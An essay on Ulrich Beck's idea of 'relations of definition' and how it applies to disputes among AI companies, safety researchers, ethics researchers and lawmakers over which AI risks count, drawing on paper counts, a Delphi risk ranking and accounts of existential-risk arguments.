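# Relations of Definition: Who Has the Power to Say What Counts as a Technological Risk

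## What Ulrich Beck meant by relations of definition

"Relations of definition" is the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for the rules, institutions and capacities that determine how a society identifies risks, what it accepts as proof of them, and who is held responsible for them. Beck (1944–2015) developed the idea with pollution, nuclear power and toxic chemicals in mind, as part of his theory of the "risk society", an industrial society that spends more and more of its effort on dangers it has created. On this view, whether a pesticide or a reactor counts as dangerous depends partly on the thing itself and partly on who has the authority, instruments and legal standing to say so. The same question now arises in disputes over artificial intelligence (AI), where companies, government testers, researchers and members of the public disagree about which dangers deserve attention and what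 would count as evidence of them.

According to Rasborg's *Ulrich Beck* (2021), Beck gave up law at Freiburg after one semester, retrained as a sociologist in Munich and later held chairs in Münster, Bamberg and Munich. His breakthrough was *Risikogesellschaft* (1986). It sold some 60,000 copies in five years, according to the introduction to the English translation, *Risk Society* (1992), a figure that very few works of post-war social science have reached.

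### Hazards that nobody can see

In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the first chapter of *Risk Society*, Beck (1986) contrasted old hazards that people could smell with radioactivity and the toxins in food, which nobody can see or smell and which may do their damage only in the next generation. Medieval cities stank, and sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century reportedly choked on its fumes before they could drown. People learn of the newer hazards through what Beck called the "sensory organs" of science: theories, experiments and measuring instruments. A mother who breastfeeds can't detect DDT in her milk herself, so someone has to ask a laboratory to test for it.

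For Beck, a measurement such as lead in a child's blood becomes a risk only when someone adds a causal story that ties it to industry and people judge the result against some idea of a life worth living. His example is a woman in a housing estate outside Munich, nursing her three-month-old son. The causal story connects her to people she has never met: the makers of farm chemicals, and farmers who overfertilise under pressure from European rules. Nobody can observe that connection directly, so experts have to infer it and other people have to believe them.

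The way experts set up a measurement also limits which dangers it can show. In 1985 West Germany's Council of Experts on Environmental Issues reported that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average". Beck replied that if one of two men eats two apples, each has eaten one on average. He allowed that the council might be right about lead, but he objected that an average cannot show whether a group that lives in a particular way takes in a dangerous amount. Testing pollutants one at a time has a similar flaw, since people breathe, drink and eat them together and the small doses add up.

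In Beck's later and stricter usage, a risk is a catastrophe that people anticipate but that has not happened. Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, a public lecture at the London School of Economics, used terrorism as an example. Once an attack takes place, it is a catastrophe and no longer a risk, and the risk is then the next attack or the loss of civil liberties. Beck (2000), in *Retorno a la teoría de la «sociedad del riesgo»*, the Spanish version of a section of his book *World Risk Society*, argued that if risks were the same as destruction, every insurance company would have gone bankrupt. A hazard, by contrast, is the substance, machine or process that could do the harm, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

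Beck illustrated the difference with a case from the 1985 council report. Nitrate from nitrogen fertiliser had barely reached the deep groundwater from which West Germans drew their drinking water, because the subsoil broke most of it down. Nobody knew how the subsoil did this or how long it would continue. The council feared that nitrate already leaching from the fields would reach the deeper layers years or decades later. The hazard was in the soil, but no catastrophe had occurred. The risk existed as an expert forecast, which could already give a government reason to change how farmers worked.

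The ignorance about the subsoil is an example of what Beck called non-knowing, which covers both what people have not yet found out and what they cannot find out before they must decide. His standard example of the second kind is the coolant CFC. It was discovered about forty-five years before the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed, in 1974, that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, and Beck held that no one could even have suspected this at the time of the invention. A careful safety test would not have helped, because nobody would have known to test for ozone damage. He thought global risks generally share three features: they are incalculable in this way, their causes and effects spread across borders and generations, and money cannot make good the damage.

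### The definition and its four clusters of questions

Beck gave his most compact account of the concept in a lecture at Seoul National University in March 2008, printed as *World at Risk*, which is also the title of one of his books. He described relations of definition as the "rules, institutions and capabilities which specify how risks are to be identified" in a particular setting, such as a nation-state or the dealings between several. Together they make up a "power matrix" with legal, epistemological (knowledge-related) and cultural sides. A court's rules of evidence would belong to it, and so would a toxicologist's convention for what counts as an effect, or a news editor's sense of what will alarm readers. Beck sorted the questions to ask about this matrix into four clusters. He gave no worked example, but the nitrate in the groundwater can serve as one.

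Beck first asked who determines that a product is hazardous, and whether responsibility lies with those who produce the risk, those who benefit from it, or those whom it may hurt. He also asked what part different publics play, and how any of this can work between countries as well as inside them. In the nitrate case, an expert council identified the hazard. A waterworks or a fertiliser manufacturer would have described the same soil differently. Responsibility was harder to assign, because everyone in the chain contributed and could blame somebody else. West German farmers went from using 143 kilograms of artificial fertiliser per hectare in 1951 to 378 in 1983, which makes them look most to blame, but Beck pointed out that the rules of the European Economic Community pushed them into intensive production, that the chemical industry supplied the means, and that the authorities went on licensing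 toxic farm chemicals that they could have restricted long before.

The second cluster concerns knowledge: what people know and do not know about the causes and scale of a danger, who may demand which information from whom, and who sets the "causal norms", the rules for when a link between cause and effect counts as established. A strict causal norm would require the waterworks to trace the nitrate in a well to particular fields. A looser one would accept as sufficient evidence that nitrate rises in the wells of districts where fertiliser use has risen. Under the strict norm, most polluted wells have no officially recognised polluter, although the chemistry underground is the same under either norm. Meeting the strict norm also depends on rights to information, because the waterworks cannot trace the nitrate without the farms' fertiliser records.

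One cluster of Beck's questions contains only the question of what counts as "proof" when knowledge and non-knowing are inseparable and every finding is a matter of probability and open to dispute. A fertiliser company can present a clean sample from the deep well as evidence that the subsoil filters the water, while the council can read it as evidence that the nitrate is still on its way. More samples will not settle the matter for years, because the two sides disagree about how long the filter will last, and only a polluted aquifer would convince everybody. Beck had noticed a related difficulty with studies of reactor safety. They estimate probabilities, and strictly speaking no accident refutes a low probability.

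Finally, Beck asked who decides on compensation for people who suffer harm, within one state or across several; how a call for precaution turns into practice; and how far those most seriously affected should participate in writing the rules. If the nitrate reaches the water, households, farmers, manufacturers or taxpayers will have to pay to treat it or drill a new well. Precaution would mean spreading less fertiliser now, while the samples are still clean, and farmers would lose income over a harm that nobody has shown. The households might have a say in that decision or might hear of it afterwards. Beck, following the French scholar François Ewald, also thought that compensation stops making sense once damage is irreversible, so prevention has to replace it.

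The burden of proof and the acceptable level have no cluster of their own, though both matter a great deal in practice. The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence and to lose the argument if it is missing. Beck mentioned it only after the list, among the established concepts that modern threats escape. The acceptable level is the amount of exposure that a rule permits. In 1986 he had treated it as something no scientist can set without relying on social values. Either can decide the nitrate case alone. If the waterworks must prove harm, the clean samples settle the matter in the manufacturer's favour, but if the manufacturer must prove safety, the same ignorance about the subsoil counts against it.

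Beck modelled the concept on Karl Marx's relations of production, the arrangements of ownership and control under which one class owns the factories and another has to sell its labour. He claimed that relations of definition are to risk society what relations of production were to capitalist society, and he called both relations of domination. In risk society, the people who take a decision also define its risks and profit from it, while others who had no part in deciding live with the side effects. Beck told his London audience that risk definition is a "power game" in which powerful actors maximise the risks of others and minimise their own. The parallel with Marx, which has its critics, concerns the power to define risks. Beck did not mean that people at risk form a class in the way that workers do. As he had argued in 1986, smog also reaches the polluter, and a person who has swallowed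 a toxin has taken nothing away from a person who has not.

### From *Risk Society* to *The Metamorphosis of the World*

In 1986, before he used the phrase "relations of definition", Beck wrote of a "struggle of all against all for the most beneficial risk definition". His best example was the dying of the forests. As long as people blamed bark beetles, squirrels or a careless forestry office, the problem was local. When they began to suspect sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, power stations and the car industry came under attack. The accused industries responded with their own "counter-science" and looked for other culprits. Beck drew the provocative conclusion that the social effect of a risk definition does not depend on its scientific validity, because sales drop and customers lose trust whether or not the causal claim is correct. The journalists, scientists and lawyers who define risks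 therefore occupy key political positions. Beck had described the contest and the people in it, but he had not yet named the standing rules under which they fought.

Beck turned to institutions two years later in *Gegengifte* ("antidotes", 1988), subtitled "organised irresponsibility". An English translation followed in 1995 as *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*. *The Metamorphosis of the World*, Mythen's review article on Beck's last book, cites Beck's 1995 work as the earlier source for relations of definition.

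*Gegengifte* grew out of a quarrel with another German sociologist, Niklas Luhmann, whose study *Ökologische Kommunikation* ("ecological communication") dates from 1986. Beck later summarised the dispute in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*. Luhmann described modern society as a set of specialised systems, each of which can deal with a danger only in its own terms: the economy in prices, politics in majorities, law in guilt, science in truth. On Beck's unfriendly reading, this meant that a danger no system can control does not exist, and that the real menace is the protesters and counter-experts (qualified people who dispute the official account of a hazard), because their noise disturbs the systems. Beck mocked this position with the slogan "Silence decontaminates!"

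Beck accepted much of the diagnosis but drew the opposite conclusion. If no system can deal with the danger, the systems have failed, and the danger is as serious as before. Each institution has its own area of competence and none has to answer for the total, so that, as Beck described it, responsibility and impunity exist side by side. This condition is called organised irresponsibility. Relations of definition help to explain how it can persist without anyone breaking a law. For example, a legal rule that requires proof of a single cause will acquit every contributor to a harm that has fifty causes.

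Beck gave the concept its own chapter in *Weltrisikogesellschaft* (2007), which appeared in English as *World at Risk* in 2009. Chapter 2, "Relations of Definition as Relations of Domination", moves from calculable, insurable risks to organised irresponsibility, then to the role of science, environmental conflict and terrorism, which he had not discussed in 1986. In his 2009 article, Beck also called for the power to define risks to be democratised. He argued that each new catastrophe revives the memory of earlier ones and so makes this power more visible and more open to dispute. He did not spell out what a democratic procedure for defining risks would look like.

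Beck died on New Year's Day 2015, leaving *The Metamorphosis of the World* unfinished. His wife, the sociologist Elisabeth Beck-Gernsheim, filled the gaps in the manuscript with John Thompson and Albert Gröber, and the book came out in 2016. According to Mythen, institutions that reproduce knowledge about risks remain pivotal in it, and it explains more fully how the media give threats their meaning. The book is more hopeful than Beck's earlier work, which dwelt on the harmful side effects of producing goods. He now looked for benefits that harmful events can bring as a side effect, such as the way Hurricane Katrina exposed inequality in the United States, and took the Edward Snowden affair as a digital example. Mythen, a sympathetic reader, doubts that Katrina did much to change how Americans share out wealth or security. His doubt is fair, and it applies to the later history of relations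 of definition too, since people may come to see who defines their risks and still be unable to do anything about it.

### Are risks real or made?

The most persistent objection to Beck is that he treats risks as both real and socially constructed. Rasborg (2012), in *‘(World) risk society’ or ‘new rationalities of risk’?*, found this ambiguity at the root of the theory. Beck writes as a realist when he argues that industry produces new dangers, and as a social constructivist when he argues that risks come into being when people define them. Rasborg saw the same ambiguity in Beck's accounts of knowledge and unawareness and of the mass media.

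In 1986 Beck called risks "both real and unreal". Twenty years later he said that without symbols, techniques of visualisation and mass media they are "nothing at all", and by 2009 he was insisting that there is "no ontology of risk", meaning that risks do not exist independently the way things do. Yet he also wrote about dying forests and pesticides in breast milk as plain facts. In *リスク認識論における実在主義とは何か*, a Japanese conference abstract on realism about risk, 川端 (Kawabata) lists four earlier critics of this realist side, from Jeffrey Alexander in 1996 to Gabe Mythen in 2004, and observes that Beck never gave it up.

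Whether risks exist independently of their definitions matters a good deal for relations of definition. If risks are nothing beyond their definitions, a company that defines a danger out of existence has made no mistake, and Beck has no ground for calling the outcome irresponsible. But if risks are simply there for instruments to find, the power to define them is a temporary problem that better science will remove. Rasborg's proposal is closer to the first view. Drawing on Alexander, Luhmann and Mitchell Dean, it treats the risk society less as a new reality driven by technology and more as a change in how late modern society understands itself, a new "semantics of crisis", or as a new way of governing people.

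Beck set out an answer more than a decade before Rasborg's article. He borrowed a distinction between impact and knowledge from the sociologist Barbara Adam. Beck wrote that risks are real because of their impacts, which come from industrial production and scientific research. Knowledge about risks depends on a culture's history and symbols and on how a society produces knowledge, which is one reason European countries handle the same risk so differently. Many years can pass between an impact and knowledge of it. Some of the Britons who died of the new variant of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, the human illness linked to infected beef, had been vegetarians in their last years, so the impact must have stayed hidden for at least that long. The use of asbestos spread during the Second World War because it was cheap and durable, while its makers ignored the medical warnings. Impacts can even grow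 because nobody knows or wants to know about them, and Beck cited the environmental ruin of Eastern Europe under communism as an example.

This answers much of the objection, because a hazard can then injure people whom no official definition covers, and a definition can be wrong. But Beck did not hold to this position consistently. In the same essay he declared that risk and the public definition of risk are the same, and in 1986 he had used "risks" for radioactivity and toxins themselves. The position is coherent only if "hazard" means something that has impacts and "risk" means what people anticipate. Relations of definition then determine which hazards a society treats as risks, for whom, and how large it takes them to be, but not the hazards' physical effects, such as what nitrate does in an aquifer.

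Even so, the answer works better for some dangers than for others. Doctors could count the patients harmed by asbestos, and their counts eventually led to a corrected definition of the risk. Nobody can yet check a forecast of something that has never happened against its impact, so the rules about who may forecast, and with what evidence, matter far more.

### The parties to the disputes over AI

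Both sorts of danger come up in disputes over AI, and the parties differ in what they can observe and what they fear. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They hold the training data, internal test results and records of use, and the largest of them publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the dangers they test for and how they respond to those they find. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their dangers; Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. AI safety researchers, many of whom work for the companies, study the misuse of AI systems, systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, and systems that escape human control. Much of what worries them lies in the future. AI ethics researchers work on discrimination, loss of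 privacy, exploitation and decisions for which nobody is accountable, and they can often point to people who have already been harmed. The publics, a word Beck used in the plural, include people who use AI systems, work alongside them, or have been scored or watched by them without knowing it. They mostly have no access to the models' inner workings or the companies' records, so they depend on journalists, campaigners and counter-experts to find out what has happened to them.

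## Competing lists of AI risks from safety and ethics researchers

Researchers have compiled many lists of AI risks. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 of these lists in a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They found that the compilers had no shared vocabulary and sometimes used one word for several problems or several words for the same problem. Their scheme has seven domains and 24 subdomains, which cover discrimination, misinformation, malicious use, environmental damage and technical failure. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Most AI companies' safety frameworks cover only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems.

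Anyone who compiles a list of AI risks has to choose a category for each one. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities", but the MIT team allowed only one place per risk, so it had to choose. That choice is fairly harmless in a database, but in a company's framework or a funder's programme it can determine whether anyone works on the problem.

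### From a category to a duty

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) describe how this happens. A company first decides internally, without consulting the public, which dangers its framework covers. For each danger, it sets a capability threshold, an ability (such as giving real help with a biological weapon) that should trigger stronger safeguards once a model has it. Someone then has to build a test for that ability, which gives researchers something to measure and makes the subject easier to fund and publish on. When a model reaches the threshold, the company has a self-imposed duty to act.

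Suppose the same model gives Black users worse answers about housing or a criminal charge. Most frameworks have no threshold for this, so they don't require the company to test for it or to act on any result. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. The chip maker NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" in its framework and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and the developer Cohere includes discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

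Something similar happens in universities. Fearnley and Habli (2025) point out in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that a research field's boundary affects what its members read, whom they work with, how others judge their work and who takes part in policy debates. One of Beck's questions was who determines that a product is hazardous. In the sequence above, the company answers much of that question at the first step, before anyone has collected evidence. The later steps are less certain. None of these studies traced a grant back to a framework, and research on chatbots would have grown after 2022 whatever the companies had written in their policies.

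### The quarrel of 2021 to 2023

Researchers had been arguing for some years about which AI dangers should come first before the public heard of the dispute. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Shmargaret Shmitchell set out the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Gebru lost her job at Google over the paper.

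In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that month. More than 30,000 people signed. As Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, some of the sharpest criticism came from other researchers who were themselves trying to reduce the dangers of AI. They objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded the harm that the industry was already doing. Soon afterwards the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco collected signatures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the warning to the European Parliament, according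 to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*

The signatories' best argument is that extinction cannot be undone. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told an interviewer in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues cease to matter. Unlike asbestos, extinction would leave nobody to correct the definition of the risk, so waiting for victims would mean waiting too long. The argument establishes that extinction would be worse than discrimination, but a funder also needs to know how likely extinction is and whether a given sum of money would make it less likely.

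The critics could point to people whom AI had already harmed. A deployed health-care algorithm referred too few Black patients for treatment, and face-analysis software made more errors with some groups than others. On this view, the people who built these systems are responsible for the results because they could have built them differently. The critics also argued that safety researchers were taking most of the scarce money and attention. Some safety researchers deny this, and the two sides also disagree about how much one kind of work takes resources from the other. Surveys can test the separate question of whether talk of extinction distracts the wider public.

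### What ten conferences published

In a November 2026 paper, Silva and Oduro tried to measure what AI safety and AI ethics researchers study. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences deal with machine learning, three with language processing and three with ethics and society. A language model sorted each paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass with longer instructions removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

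They used the narrow definition of safety found in developers' frameworks because companies act on it. This definition covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. By this measure, safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 per cent of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout, and safety overtook it in 2025.

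The two fields also rely on different evidence, as the shares below show. A paper could count under several kinds of evidence.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Examine the inner workings of models | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Draw on systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
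| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The paper's argument is about race, and the sorting rules affect it. A paper on social bias in language models counted as ethics unless it treated the bias mainly as a frontier safety problem. Silva and Oduro therefore concede that "race research is classified as ethics" is partly true because of the sorting rules. They do not base their argument on that finding, and offer three other measures that they consider independent of the labels.

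Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. But this figure depends on the labels, because the rules had already moved most papers on bias out of the safety category. The gap between 11 and 78 per cent in the table also depends on them, since ethics was defined as research on harm to people and groups. The wording of the abstracts is better evidence because it does not depend on the labels. Of the 254 papers in either category that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Place of publication does not depend on the labels either, and 139 of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5 per cent of all the papers.

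Some of those papers concern harm caused by safety measures. Researchers found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to align a model with human wishes, can harm speakers of African American English. They presented this as a problem of ethics rather than safety. If a company's duties apply only to failures of "safety", those duties may not cover harm caused by its own safety work.

The numbers are also awkward for safety researchers because only 28 safety papers in six years were about control of AI systems, deception by them, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. These topics are close to the reasons companies give for having frameworks. Interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72 per cent of the safety papers. The figure of 28 probably understates the work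 being done, because the study left out workshops, preprints and industry reports, where developers publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities.

The apparent size of the AI safety field depends heavily on how safety is defined. *Mind the Gap!* (2026), by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, counted robustness and explainability as safety. When Silva and Oduro compared that classification with their own, the two agreed on 81 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but on only 27 per cent of those they had called safety. Researchers seem to agree fairly well on what AI ethics is, but they do not agree on what AI safety is, even though companies describe their duties in terms of safety.

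### Has "safety" been stretched?

Fearnley and Habli think the word has changed its meaning, and they call this "concept creep". The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term in 2016 for the way words about harm come to cover more and more. In the 1970s "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It now also covers other kinds of behaviour, such as adults shunning a colleague, and milder ones, such as a single act that nobody intended as bullying.

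Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial electronics, in which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that AI researchers have since added two new kinds of harm, systemic injustice and existential risk (the danger of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers). Researchers have also lowered the threshold for harm to health, so that it now includes anxiety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. If this history is right, neither safety nor ethics researchers can claim the original meaning of "safety", because both groups' concerns were added later.

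The definition of safety has stretched less than this suggests, though. Human extinction would harm health by any standard, and so does an algorithm that keeps sick patients from treatment. A traditional engineer could accept both as safety problems without changing the definition. But they might well reject the evidence, since extinction has never happened and the algorithm's harm shows up only in statistics about groups.

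The case for defining AI safety broadly is based on how AI systems cause harm. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* in 2023 that people use unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of rights and democracy, so making AI safe must include protecting those values. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked in the same year for a definition that covers accidents, misuse, damage to social institutions, and poor working conditions further up the supply chain. Testing only the model will miss harms that depend on who uses it and where. Fearnley and Habli add that a broad view makes it easier to see how one risk contributes to another. It could also improve safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, because developers would have to specify which harms they mean.

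The opposing worry is that a definition of safety that covers everything is too broad for inspectors to use. John Tasioulas, then director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American agency for workplace safety also having to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs. A vague definition can also help companies, because a developer may present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety, a practice critics call "safetywashing".

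Fearnley and Habli take no side, and ask only that people say which meaning of "safety" they are using. That would clear up a good deal of confusion, but it would not help with the harder problem that only some people's definitions have consequences. An ethics researcher who defines safety broadly produces a paper, whereas a developer's narrow definition determines what its staff test before a release.

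The word "risk" has had less attention. A 2026 review in the journal *AI and Ethics* examined what researchers mean by "AI risk" and excluded texts that named risks without discussing what makes something a risk. According to the *Supplementary Materials (AI Risk: Structuring the Debate)*, 81 texts qualified, 60 of them journal articles. Judging by the titles, about a dozen deal with the European Union's AI Act and about eight with catastrophe or human-level AI. Some of the academic thinking about the word has therefore come from people interpreting a statute, whose needs differ from those of people trying to anticipate a disaster.

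### The assumptions behind existential risk

Bareis and colleagues studied what scholars take for granted when they write about AI escaping human control. They searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024, found 233 entries and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

Bareis and colleagues criticise many of the papers for treating AI as a rival to humanity. Some papers define dangerous AI by consciousness or self-awareness, and predict that these will emerge without explaining how. Many also put numbers on the unknown. One author estimated a 5 per cent chance of human-level AI within a few years, and another argued that AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make guesses seem objective and implicitly call for action. Their main objection is that almost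 none of the papers discussed the chips, money, data centres and politics on which AI depends, and most described the technology as if it developed by itself. They would like researchers to spend less effort on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how AI is already built into society.

Bristow and colleagues summarise the reply from safety researchers, who say that AI capabilities are growing at an unpredictable pace and that nobody has a method for ensuring an AI system's goals are compatible with human ones. They also say that critics have often responded with ridicule, such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect", instead of arguments.

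The argument for existential risk doesn't require AI to be conscious, which answers the complaint about consciousness. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reconstruct the reasoning of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a prominent pessimist. He holds that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of errors indefinitely, and that an existential failure allows no second try. He concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control. None of these steps assumes that AI is conscious, though each can be disputed.

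The complaint about numbers is harder to settle. A probability for an unprecedented event isn't based on a record of past cases, and readers may trust it too much. But a government that declines to estimate the chance still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and if it spends nothing, it has in effect treated the chance as negligible. Beck would have recognised this as a problem of non-knowing.

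Bareis and colleagues' strongest criticism is that the papers they read leave out chips and politics. They note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, but their search excluded these, so the sample may not contain the best version of the case. One of the few papers they praise, by the philosopher David Thorstad, predicted that physical limits and declining research productivity would hold AI back, but AI systems have so far kept improving quickly.

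### Why informed people disagree

Koçak and colleagues took Yampolskiy's argument from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an American interview programme. They used several language models to break down what its guests said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026 into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. Each premise was a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They then used the models to pair optimists with pessimists on the same topic and look for contradictions between their premises.

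On existential risk, the optimist and the pessimist flatly disagreed in 82 per cent of 9,182 pairs. Causal claims made up 29 per cent of the premises but 40 per cent of the root disagreements (those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others). Forecasts made up 11 per cent of the premises but 26 per cent of the root disagreements. Facts about the present and value judgements each made up a smaller share of the root disagreements than of the premises. Yampolskiy and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but Yampolskiy expects a failure from which nobody recovers. LeCun expects powerful AI to arrive gradually, and he thinks people's own AI assistants will block hostile ones much as a filter blocks junk mail.

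In the dispute over AI companions, only 26 per cent of the opposed pairs contradicted each other, and more of the disagreement concerned values and what counts as a genuine human relationship. The sample was too small to be sure that this dispute was different.

These results are somewhat encouraging, since people can test causal claims and wait to see whether forecasts come true. But the study compared optimists with pessimists on one topic at a time, and safety and ethics researchers are often both pessimistic, but about different things. The study's method would not detect a disagreement over which topics belong on the list or which should be at the top.

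### Ranking 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped compile the MIT database, put that question to specialists. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the probability and severity of harm only for the risks they knew well, so the number of ratings for each of the 24 risks ranged from 34 to 163.

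On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, 21.5 per cent, just ahead of weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed that governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The first two are standard concerns of safety researchers, and the other three are usually associated with ethics researchers.

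This study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy and privacy. Saeri and colleagues admit that these are not equivalent, and that experts may have had quite different events in mind. They raised the financial threshold from 10 billion dollars after a pilot test because some AI risks already cost more than that each year, so the lower threshold would have counted some present-day losses as catastrophes.

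The scale's ten areas of harm also did not include harm to AI systems, even though risk to their welfare was one of the 24 entries. Experts had to use the human rights column instead, which many found difficult. The team sensibly left these ratings out of its charts and warned readers not to conclude from the low scores that the panel thought the matter unimportant, since the form's design could also have produced them.

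The percentages should be treated with caution because some experts had nominated themselves, 79 per cent came from Europe or North America, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes in their own field higher odds than trained forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but for a much worse event, with some 800 million deaths. The ranking of the risks is probably more trustworthy than the probabilities, although the top five had almost the same severity scores, between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale.

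The panel judged users and the affected public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This resembles Beck's distinction between people who decide and people who live with the side effects.

### Are there really two camps?

Some evidence supports this idea. Silva and Oduro found that 97 per cent of the safety papers they counted appeared at the machine-learning and language conferences, and only 63 papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. Roytburg and Miller had already found that safety and ethics researchers were separated in their co-author networks. Researchers who seldom write together or attend the same conferences can easily misjudge one another.

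Bristow and colleagues nevertheless call the division into two camps a caricature. They accept that the groups really do disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. They also see a difference in values, with safety researchers tending to weigh the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, and ethics researchers attending first to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. But both groups distrust the companies' commitment to behaving responsibly, worry about competitive pressure and support many of the same regulations. Many other disagreements, such as whether to release models openly, do not split safety researchers from ethics researchers.

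The Delphi results mostly support them. When the experts each picked three top concerns from the whole list, no more than 27 per cent of them chose any single risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by concentration of power and then disinformation. If the panel had consisted of two blocs, one would expect two clusters of answers. The evidence is indirect, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which group they belonged to. Neither field is uniform. Almost half of the ethics papers at two of the big machine-learning conferences concern privacy, while the specialised ethics conferences publish far more on governance and accountability.

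In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) offer a more useful division based on behaviour: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and "critical bridging", which is their focus. The same researcher could attack the other side in an open letter and work with it on a standard a year later. On this evidence, "two camps" describes who publishes where and with whom, but is a poor guide to what any particular researcher fears.

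It also does not reliably show which risks the companies have left out. The Delphi panel put concentration of power among the five most severe risks, and one expert remarked that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. Yet concentration of power is not among the dangers that the companies' safety frameworks agree on.

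## How laws and government institutes define AI risk

A legal definition of AI risk binds people who never agreed to it, and it is harder to change than a company's safety framework, which the company can rewrite whenever it likes. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written several such definitions since 2023, and these lawmakers disagree about what counts as "AI risk" at least as much as the researchers do.

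### How an official definition works

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces the method behind many of these laws to Britain in the 1990s, when policy makers complained that excessive rules were holding industry back. Under "risk-based" regulation, officials would concentrate on the most dangerous activities and leave the rest alone. Fry uses a list by the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin of five things any such regulator must do: decide who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risks, sort them into categories, and assign staff and powers to each category. Science can help a good deal with assessing the risks but, as Beck argued, it can't decide on its own how much risk is tolerable.

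Fry gives the example of European meat inspection, where the risk is to public health and inspectors measure it by the presence of bacteria such as salmonella. If they find a problem, they examine the animal or carcass further. The procedure does not cover low pay in the slaughterhouse, even when it is obvious to the inspector. An AI statute similarly limits which risks count in its definitions section, usually by naming the companies it covers, the harms it includes and some harms it excludes.

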